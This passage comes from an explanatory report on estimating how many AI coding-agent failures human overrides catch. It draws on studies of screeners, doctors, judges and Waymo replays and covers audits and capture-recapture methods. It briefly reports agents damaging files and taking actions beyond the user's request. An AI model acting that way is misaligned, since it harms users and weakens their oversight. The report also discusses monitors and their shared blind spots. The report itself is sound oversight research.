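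Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a low score for human review, because it published the result to justify making auto mode the default. In the same announcement, it reported that among flagged real sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval than with auto mode. That is consistent with a low catch rate, but it comes from the same interested source. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss most dangerous commands, but each company should measure its own catch rate rather than rely on this one.

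### What 20 correct overrides imply

Dividing the number of correct overrides by the catch rate gives an estimate of the total number of failures. For 20 correct overrides:

| Catch rate | Failures | Failures that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 23 | 3 |
| 60% | 33 | 13 |
| 13.6% | 147 | 127 |
| 5% | 400 | 380 |

The estimate is rough even if the seeds resemble real failures. Just the interval around Anthropic's 13.6% gives a range of 127 to 172 failures, and chance variation in the number of overrides widens that range.

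An average catch rate can also mislead. Suppose 10 of the 20 overrides came early in sessions, when engineers catch 17% of failures, and the other 10 came after 50 prompts, when they catch 5%. The early overrides imply 59 failures and the late ones imply 200, for a total of 259 rather than the 147 implied by the average rate. So the company needs to know when in a session each seed and each real override occurred.

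A seeded test of permission prompts covers only the actions that produce a prompt. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips prompts. If failures are equally common in those sessions and nobody interrupts the agent, a catch rate of 13.6% on prompts falls to about 10% overall. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

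### Airport screeners and rare targets

Airport screeners do much better on projected threat images than Anthropic's testers did on dangerous commands. Screeners usually detect 80% to 90% of the images, and they detected 88% at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. The system shows them their results, and at many airports those who score too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

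Checkpoints have done far worse in undercover tests. Good Morning America recalled a 2015 report that US checkpoints had failed to stop inspectors with weapons or explosives 95% of the time. Inspectors try to get hidden items past an entire checkpoint, including body searches, whereas a projected image tests only whether somebody looking at an X-ray notices a weapon. The difference therefore doesn't mean that screeners failed to see weapons on the X-ray, but an official who knew only the 88% figure would have greatly overestimated how many weapons the checkpoint stopped. A company that seeds only obvious deletion commands could likewise overestimate how many agent failures people catch.

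People also miss things because those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%. Participants then missed 30% of targets, up from 7%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons of this kind to find out what changes. They distinguished a person's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell targets from harmless items, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Both can be calculated from the catch rate *c* and the false override rate *f*:

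$$\text{sensitivity} = z(c) - z(f), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(c) + z(f)\big]$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose sharply, meaning they became less willing to report a target. Their sensitivity, or ability to recognise a target, did not change significantly.

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of failures and wrongly stop 2% of harmless actions. If they remain equally able to tell the two apart but become more reluctant to intervene, so that they stop only 0.5% of harmless actions, their catch rate falls to 39%.

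Professional radiologists and security officers were not significantly less affected than novices. The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept hearing that nothing was there. This is a reason for companies to be wary of constantly telling reviewers that their approvals were correct. The true effect may be smaller than the pooled estimate, because small studies reported the largest shifts. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, so the size of the effect is uncertain when only one action in 10,000 is dangerous.

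### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors can miss an error even when they have the evidence to catch it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

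| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures for wrong advice are close to catch rates but may be slightly too low, since a radiologist could have rejected the advice and then chosen another wrong rating. Rarity cannot be the main explanation, because almost a third of the later ratings were wrong. A warning may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable.

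*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong automated diagnoses of an irregular heart rhythm in about a quarter of cases, so they presumably caught the rest.

### Call screeners who saw wrong risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study errors in real decisions. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a computer system gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the system flagged the case for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Because of the fault, some scores were calculated from wrong data.

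In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag but 57% of those the system had flagged by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, despite needing permission each time.

Workers also noticed when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results of social workers' visits supported these choices. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

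These results are encouraging, but workers overrode 34% of all mandatory flags, so they must have rejected many correct ones too. They also investigated 30% of the other cases in the same range, so they would probably have investigated some of the underestimated cases without noticing anything wrong. The recalculated score is only what the model should have displayed, which may differ from the child's true risk.

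De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the workers did not simply follow the score. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were often correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Engineers who have only worked with a coding agent may lack that experience.

### What separates high from low catch rates

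Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people from outside the software industry on an agent that handled email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 people approved or refused each of 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked about 60% of these overreaching actions, far more than the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

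| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | A dangerous command | 13.6% | The text of the command |
| Yan's participants | Actions beyond the user's request | 60% | A plain-language description |
| Baggage screeners | Projected threat images | 88% | The X-ray image |
| US checkpoints | Undercover inspectors' weapons and explosives | 5% | Passengers and their bags |
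| Radiologists | Wrong ratings from a supposed AI | 20% to 46% | The mammogram |
| Call screeners | Mistaken mandatory flags | 43% | The call and the family's records |

The tasks in the table differ too much to isolate causes, but people seem to catch more failures when they can see what an action will do. Yan's prompts named the data, recipient or amount of money involved, whereas it may take an expert reading closely to tell what a shell command will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, conclude from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that people need to understand the system, see its actions, be able to control it and have time to step in. A permission prompt gives the reviewer control and time, but often little knowledge of what the command will do.

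Clear descriptions don't help if the reviewer sees nothing wrong with the action. Yan's participants blocked 79% of attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may have been happy for the agent to make the call. A company should agree on what counts as a failure before it counts approvals as missed failures.

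Showing people fewer harmless actions may not be enough either. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved 8 harmless actions and left the other 10 for participants to decide, including all 7 that went too far. These participants blocked 54% of the 7, no better than those who reviewed every action.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, messages, deletions and private data, but mostly chose to have the agent ask each time. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about, and the system blocked only 40% of excessive actions overall. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so asking reviewers whether they feel in control can't replace testing them.

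## Checking whether each override was needed

A seeded test estimates what share of failures engineers catch. To estimate the total number of failures from that share, a company also has to know how many of its real overrides were needed. The log doesn't record this, because once an engineer stops an action, nobody sees what it would have done. A Tesla owner quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) had taken the wheel before the car could make a turn. "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened," said the driver, who thought it probably would have.

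A company can ask people why they intervened, have experts judge the cases afterwards, or simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Asking is the cheapest and simulation usually the most expensive.

### Asking people for their reasons

Whenever somebody overrides the agent, the software shows a short list of reasons and a comment box. An analyst then separates the answers that describe a danger ("would have deleted my work") from the others ("too slow") and counts only the overrides in the first group as possibly having prevented harm.

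The main error is that a stated reason may not match what the person knew or did. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared doctors' reasons for overriding warnings about dangerous drug combinations with patients' records in 36 primary care practices. To override a serious warning, a doctor had to pick a reason from a menu. The researchers drew 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often. In 44% of them, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as the warning recommended. The researchers followed up 121 of these promises, all in cases where they considered the override acceptable, and found that the doctor had ordered the right test in time in only 43 (36%). Doctors who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. In another 98 cases the doctor chose "other", and only 18 of those included an explanation.

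Some of these doctors may have meant to order the test but forgotten, and typical prescribers may be more reliable than the heaviest overriders. Still, people who must choose from a menu before they can continue working will often click the quickest option. A company that collects override reasons should check a sample of them against the session records.

Later entries in the log can provide another check. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many doctors who seemed to accept a warning later prescribed the same drug. The researchers therefore counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. Similarly, an engineer who rejects an agent's command and runs it unchanged ten minutes later probably did not think it was dangerous.

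### Why people interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason without asking the users why they interrupted. It used Claude to infer a reason for each interruption from the surrounding session and to group similar reasons. Staff merged and renamed some of the groups, but privacy rules kept them from reading the sessions. The labels are therefore guesses by the same family of models that the users were interrupting.

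The five reasons that Anthropic lists cover 68% of interruptions. In 7% of interruptions, users wanted to take the next step themselves. Adding the cases where users had enough help or changed the task brings the share to 19%, and if the labels are right, none of these interruptions prevented harm. The true share that prevented no harm is probably much higher, because an agent that lacks some technical context will usually only write code that doesn't work. Some interruptions of slow, hanging or excessive agents may have prevented harm, since an agent that does too much may be about to break something, but a slow agent is only annoying.

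Anthropic's findings give mixed support to the idea that interventions measure failure:

| Finding | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while success on the hardest tasks doubled | Yes. An agent that fails less should need less correction |
| 32% of interruptions supplied context or corrections | Partly. Some of these corrections may have stopped a failure |
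| 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or excessive | Mostly not |
| 19% came from users who took over, had enough help or changed the task | No |
| Interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns as users gained experience | No. The users changed, and the agent need not have |
| On complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it | No. Most of its questions had nothing to do with danger |

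The staff figures are the best evidence for the count, but they are weaker than they look. The success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the number of interventions is an average over all sessions. Claude also judged both how hard each task was and whether it succeeded. Anthropic did not report how much harm the agent did in August or December, so the figures link interventions to task success but can't show whether interventions are linked to harm.

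People intervene more as they gain experience, which is harder to explain if interventions measure failure, but it fits the change in how they supervise the agent. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic says experienced users may also take on harder tasks.

Claude Code escalates to the user when it asks a question. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Counting every question as a near miss would therefore make a cautious agent look dangerous. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments, so frequent questions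 don't show that an agent is safe.

### Review by experts

Before anyone reads a case for an expert review, the company writes down what makes an override necessary. It then draws a random sample of overrides and removes from each case the agent's version, the name of the person who intervened and anything that happened later. Two experts judge each case separately, and a third settles their disagreements. The company should publish how often the first two agreed.

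Even a small review of this kind can be useful. In the opening example, engineers made 2,000 overrides in March. If experts judged 100 of them and found that 10 were needed, the company could estimate that about 200 of the 2,000 were needed, with a 95% interval from 110 to 350.

The main weakness of expert review is that its results depend on the criteria and on what the record contains. Slight and colleagues judged 68% of their 496 overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reported that only 29% of 289 overrides of warnings about drugs and kidney function were appropriate. In a study of six intensive care units, 82% of overrides were judged appropriate. The warnings differed, so some of this variation must be real, but the rules for judging overrides differed too. For example, Slight and colleagues classed overrides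 of certain drug combinations as inappropriate at the first screening, before anyone read the patient's chart in detail. In the intensive care study, the two pharmacists who judged the overrides agreed in 92% of cases, which shows that they applied the rules in the same way, but the rules themselves could still have been bad.

The criteria also determine whose mistakes count. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 takeovers during 14,292 km of remote driving in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car. It left out takeovers caused by technical failures or by other road users' misbehaviour. That suits a study of remote drivers' errors, but a company that applied the same rule to a self-driving car would not measure how well the car copes with other people's bad driving.

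### Harm after overridden medication alerts

In the medication studies, a doctor writes a prescription, the software shows a warning, and the doctor goes ahead anyway. The doctor is overriding advice, whereas an engineer who stops a coding agent overrides an action. An override in these studies therefore bypasses a safeguard, and a high override rate may mean that the software gives too many false alarms. An "appropriate" override means that the doctor was right to ignore the warning.

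This difference has one advantage for researchers. Once the patient has taken the drug, they can find out whether it did harm, and so test whether the experts' judgements predict anything. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, found five studies that made this comparison. The intensive care study gives separate results for each type of alert:

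| Type of alert | Adverse drug events per 100 appropriate overrides | Adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |
| All types | 2.7 | 16.5 |

After adjustment for how ill the patients were and other differences, the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high when the experts had judged the override inappropriate. The people who decided whether a drug had harmed the patient did not know that judgement, so it could not have influenced them. The evidence is still somewhat limited, because there were only 56 events and all but 4 might have had a cause other than the drug. AHRQ's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier study of more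 than 47,000 overridden alerts, which identified just 7 adverse events, though these too were more likely after inappropriate overrides.

These results suggest that experts with written criteria can tell risky decisions from safe ones, at least in a field with good records and established guidelines. An agent developer can repeat the test on actions that engineers approved, but not on its overrides, because the stopped actions have no outcomes. Experts who don't know the outcomes would pick out the approved actions they would have stopped, and the developer would check whether these caused more harm than the rest. If they didn't, the developer would have little reason to trust the same experts' opinion of its overrides.

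### Judges who overrode risk scores

Bail judges can override an algorithm's advice in either direction, but the outcome can be checked in only one. If the algorithm recommends keeping a defendant in jail and the judge releases them, anyone can see whether they return to court. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge refuses, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done, just as nobody finds out what would have happened when an engineer refuses an agent's action.

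Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all its recommendations.

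A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more people, or fewer, than it recommends. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here *M<sub>j</sub>* is the share of defendants released by judge *j* who went on to miss court or be arrested. *M<sub>s(j)</sub>* is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive difference means the judge's overrides made decisions worse.

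The judge's rate is recorded, but the researchers had to estimate the algorithm's from differences between judges, because judges detained some of the people it would have released. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of low-scoring defendants, and 14%, 16% and 17% of those released, respectively, commit misconduct. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 18% for the whole group, including the people real judges detained.

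Overall, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting a judge's overrides would not have shown whether that judge did better than the algorithm.

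These estimates assume that the researchers extended the line correctly and that judges care only about misconduct, which is what the law in that city tells them to consider. The results were similar when the researchers drew the line in other ways and used other definitions of misconduct. Without the random assignment, assuming the best and then the worst about everyone in jail would have shown only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

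The judges seem to have been less discerning than the call screeners in Allegheny County, who often noticed mistaken risk scores. This may be because the screeners had heard the call, whereas the judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes.

A developer could use the same method by randomly assigning sessions to reviewers who differ in how readily they step in. Extending the trend in harm across these reviewers to one who never intervenes would estimate how much harm the agent would do alone. The harms must be frequent, such as broken builds, because the estimate would be far too uncertain for rare ones.

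### Waymo's replay of its disengagements

Counterfactual replay simulates what would have happened if the person had not intervened. The fullest published example is now mainly of historical interest as a verdict on the cars, since it concerns software from 2019. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles that the company's self-driving cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. For each disengagement by an operator, Waymo took these steps:

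1. It gave the self-driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, along with the sensor recordings, and simulated where the car would have gone. It used the same version of the software that had been driving.
2. It compared the simulated path with the recorded movements of everyone else nearby. If the car never overlapped with anyone, Waymo concluded that there would have been no contact.
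3. If there was an overlap, it replaced the other person's recorded movement with the output of a model of how people try to avoid collisions, including how fast they react and how hard they brake or swerve.
4. If the two still touched, it estimated how severe the collision would have been from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

The model of human reactions is necessary because the recording shows how people responded to the operator's driving. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross. The operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind doesn't need to brake. In a replay where the car keeps slowing, the recorded driver behind would hit it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

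More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. In the rest, Waymo counted 29 simulated contacts, alongside 18 real ones:

| Expected severity | Real contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| Some chance of injury, airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |
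| Total | 18 | 29 |

There were 20 real contacts. In two of them, the operator had made the collision milder, so Waymo listed the worse simulated version instead. One of the others happened with nobody at the wheel. Cars with operators had 19 real contacts, or one every 321,000 miles, and the operators prevented another 27. Without the operators, there would have been a contact about every 133,000 miles. A company that plans to remove its operators needs to know the rate without them, which can't be calculated from a count of disengagements.

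The replay also shows how few disengagements prevented a collision. If 27 contacts are less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, most of them for reasons unrelated to safety. The share is much higher when disengagements are defined more narrowly. Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) quotes earlier figures from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. Chris Urmson, who headed the project's engineering, published them from its reports to California, which required companies to list only certain disengagements. Of 69 that were related to safety, 13 (19%) would have ended in contact, two of them with traffic cones. The rate of these simulated contacts fell roughly elevenfold, from 8 in about 53,000 miles in late 2014 to 5 in about 370,000 miles in 2015. Simulated contacts are a much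 better measure of failure than the raw number of disengagements.

Nearly all of the 47 contacts in the 2020 study involved a mistake by another road user, such as running a red light. The remote-driving study excluded other road users' misbehaviour, and under that rule Waymo would have reported almost none of these contacts.

### The dependence on models of human reactions

The main error in replay comes from guessing how other road users would have behaved. Waymo's models of this behavior are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun them. The company calibrated them on recordings of real collisions and near misses, but for simplicity each model produced a single response to a given situation. Real drivers respond differently from one another, and a collision may depend on whether a driver is looking at the road.

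In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo vehicle's lane at night. Waymo reasonably assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to react, and the simulation ended in a collision at 29 mph. If Waymo had assumed an alert driver who swerved, the simulation might have ended without contact.

The simulations could also miss collisions. Waymo applied its reaction models only where the first simulation produced an overlap. In other cases, it assumed that people would have moved just as they did after the operator took over, though somebody might have reacted badly to what the car would have done. If one in a thousand of the 27,000 or more apparently harmless disengagements would have ended in a collision without the operator because another driver was distracted, the number of prevented contacts would double. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations could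 be wrong in either direction and suggest assigning each outcome a probability.

A 2026 dispute concerned the same kind of model. In January, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that in the company's model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that a careful driver would have responded earlier to the surroundings, since it was drop-off time and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars. A simulation that starts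 when the child appears leaves out any slowing down a human driver would have done before then. Replays of overrides have a similar weakness, because they start when the person steps in, and the agent's mistake may have come well before that.

### Newer driving simulators

Developers now also use driving world models, which are AI systems that generate video of what a car's cameras would see if it drove differently. Many of them leave out evidence that a replay needs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, distinguish between two predictions:

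$$p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^{+}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(Y \mid H, a')$$

*H* is the recording up to the moment when the car's action changes, *a′* is the alternative action, *Y* is what follows, and *F*<sup>+</sup> is what the cameras recorded afterwards. The prediction on the left uses *F*<sup>+</sup> to infer what would have happened in that particular episode, while the one on the right ignores it and produces some plausible future. If a red car pulled out of a side street just after the operator took over, it would probably have pulled out anyway, but a model given only *H* has no information that it was there.

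Nobody can check such predictions on real roads, because each situation happens only once. Zhang and colleagues therefore built 186 test cases in a simulator, where they could run the same traffic again with a different action. They scored each generated video from 0 (the event was missing) to 1 (the event was fully reproduced). Two existing models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, and between 0.64 and 0.70 when the researchers added evidence from the later recording. Waymo's 2020 method already used such evidence, since it started from the recorded movements of other road users.

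The test covers only about one second after the action changes, and the other vehicles follow a fixed script. Longer replays need simulated road users who react to the car. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests simulators on cases where the car departs so far from its recorded path that others would hit or nearly hit it if they repeated their recorded movements. *ReactDrive* (2026) generates video of such reactions and reports fewer frames with a possible collision than competing models. That may be a sign of realism, but real people sometimes crash, so a simulator in which everybody reacts well would make overrides look less necessary than they were.

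### Replaying a coding agent

Coding agents should be easier to replay than cars, because a developer can often copy everything that matters. The developer restores an isolated copy of the project to its state just before the override, runs the rejected command there, and checks what the command deleted, changed or tried to send elsewhere. The developer then lets the agent continue, since it may correct its own mistake. The agent may act differently each time, so the developer should repeat the replay. If 6 of 20 runs end in harm, the developer can count the override as 0.3 of a correct one. Schwall and colleagues suggested this kind of probability for cars.

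Replay errs mainly when the copy is incomplete. A command that wipes a live database may do nothing in a copy with no database connected, and the replay would then classify a vital override as unnecessary. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the copy a stand-in database and fake passwords, and by having an expert review any command that tried to reach a missing system. Replay also cannot show whether a harmless but unwanted change justified an override, because that depends on what the engineer had asked for.

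## Estimating the harm nobody flagged

Replays and expert reviews of overrides can't reveal the failures that nobody stopped. The invented coding agent from the simple model shows how a company can estimate how many there were. The agent took 100,000 actions, and engineers overrode 2,580 of them. Experts reviewed the overrides and found that 600 had stopped a failure. There were actually 1,000 failures, so the other 400 are among the 97,420 actions that nobody overrode, but the company doesn't know that.

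### Random audits

The most reliable method is to have experts closely examine a random sample of the actions nobody overrode. Suppose they audit 2,000 and find 8 failures, or 0.4%. At that rate, the 97,420 actions nobody overrode would include about 390 missed failures. Engineers caught another 600, so the estimated total is about 990, of which they caught about 61%.

Because the experts found only eight missed failures, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 170 to 770, and the catch rate could be anywhere from 44% to 78%. To estimate the total to within about 20%, they would have to find roughly 100 missed failures, which means auditing about 24,000 actions. At three minutes per action, that would take 1,200 hours instead of 100.

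*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design to count breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. Hospitals report confirmed recurrences but miss others, so the researchers also used a review of medical records for a random sample of 200 patients. They count the confirmed cases in full and use the random sample to estimate recurrences among everyone else. Using both sources makes the estimate more precise. If the company ignored its overrides and audited 2,000 of all 100,000 actions, it would expect to find 20 failures, giving an interval of 610 to 1,540 for the total number of failures. Drawing the audit only from actions nobody overrode, then adding the 600 known failures, narrows the interval to 770 to 1,370.

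Auditors will often prefer to look where they expect trouble. Such targeted audits find more failures per hour, but a company can't use them to estimate the failure rate unless it knows how likely each action was to be selected. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) would give auditors of AI-run research wide discretion over what to examine, but recommends choosing a portion at random so that an organisation can follow trends. The same mix of discretionary and random selection suits coding agents.

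Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they review about 2,000 unflagged actions and report 8 failures. If they wrongly call one harmless action in 500 a failure, about 4 of the 8 will be false, so a second expert should confirm each one. If all 8 are real but the auditors recognise only 80% of real failures, the sample contains about 10. Waiting a few weeks before the audit gives delayed failures time to appear.

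### Correcting the override count

A company can also estimate the failure rate from the override count, using the catch rate *c* from seeded tests and the false override rate *f* from checking whether overrides were needed. Rearranging the model's formula for overrides gives

$$p = \frac{O-f}{c-f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With *O* at 2.58%, *c* at 60% and *f* at 2%, it gives the correct failure rate of 1%. But a small error in *f* ruins the estimate:

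| Assumed *f* | Estimated failure rate | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1.34% | 1,340 |
| 2.0% | 1.00% | 1,000 |
| 2.2% | 0.66% | 660 |
| 2.4% | 0.31% | 310 |
| 2.6% | −0.03% | Impossible |

The estimate is sensitive to *f* because most overrides are false, so the formula takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Errors in *c* matter less. Changing *c* from 60% to 50% gives a failure rate of 1.21%, and changing it to 70% gives 0.85%. Measuring *f* to within 0.2 percentage points would take a test with about 19,000 harmless actions, and the estimate could still be a third too high or too low.

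Medical tests have the same problem when a disease is rare. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The test's false positive rate came from a separate study that included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%.

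A company that gets a negative estimate at least knows that its *c* or *f* doesn't fit the actions it is counting. A plausible estimate can be wrong for the same reason, since error rates measured on one set of cases may not apply to another. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, which corrects human reviews of alarms from industrial machinery, therefore uses a range for *f* of 5% to 10% for groups of mostly clear recordings and 15% to 30% for a group with many difficult ones. A company should likewise publish its estimate for a range of *f*.

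Companies that can check their own overrides are better off dividing the number of needed overrides by the catch rate. Here, 600 divided by 60% gives 1,000 failures, without using *f*. The Rogan-Gladen correction is mainly useful when *f* comes from another source, such as a test or an earlier month.

### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture doesn't require a known catch rate. A biologist marks some animals, releases them, and later checks what share of a new catch carries a mark. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who devised it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. The method works for any search by two people or machines.

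Suppose the company also runs an automatic detector over all 100,000 actions, including the ones engineers stopped, and experts confirm what it finds. Engineers found 600 failures, the detector found 500, and 300 of these were the same. The detector therefore found half of the failures that engineers caught. If it found half of all failures, there must be 1,000:

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{600 \times 500}{300} = 1{,}000$$

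Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers each detector found, and *m* is the number both found. Together they found 800, so both missed 200. The formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study that used the method to count infections, gives a 95% interval for the total of about 950 to 1,050.

That interval is far narrower than the audit's, but it depends on the engineers and the detector catching failures independently. If they tend to miss the same failures, the estimate will be too low. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 failures are obvious and 500 are subtle. Engineers catch 450 obvious and 150 subtle ones, while the detector finds 400 and 100. The totals are still 600 and 500, but if the two are independent within each group, they now have about 390 failures in common. The formula then gives 769, with an interval from about 750 to 790, and more data would narrow that interval without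 moving it closer to the true 1,000.

Anthropic's seeded test of 1,053 people can check the formula because the company knew there were 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937, including 137 that testers also refused. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 978, which is 7% too low. The error is small because the classifier blocked 89% of the commands, leaving few for both to miss. A weaker detector with the same blind spots as the reviewers could produce a much larger error.

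OpenAI has a similar pair of detectors for its internal coding agents: an automatic monitor and employee reports. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. Employees probably report the most obvious misbehaviour, so this overlap is weak evidence about subtle cases, even though capture-recapture would imply that the monitor missed nothing.

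A second AI model may not help much as a detector if it resembles the agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models audits in which reviewers from the same model family share blind spots. In its example, the internal audit finds and reports no more than about 6% of the faults in any class that the agent missed. This figure illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it, because the model's parameters are assumptions.

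Official registers can also depend on each other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how, after a death at work in Norway, the police and the labour inspectorate may inform the doctor who completes the death certificate. An engineer who stops an action and then files an incident report links the company's two lists in the same way. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because researchers need a third to check whether the other two are independent.

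Dependence can also be negative. If a detector examines only the actions that engineers approved, it will never find a failure they caught, and the formula will divide by zero. Doerfler and colleagues point out that a random audit of all actions avoids both kinds of dependence, because chance alone determines which actions the auditors see.

### Failures that never enter the test set

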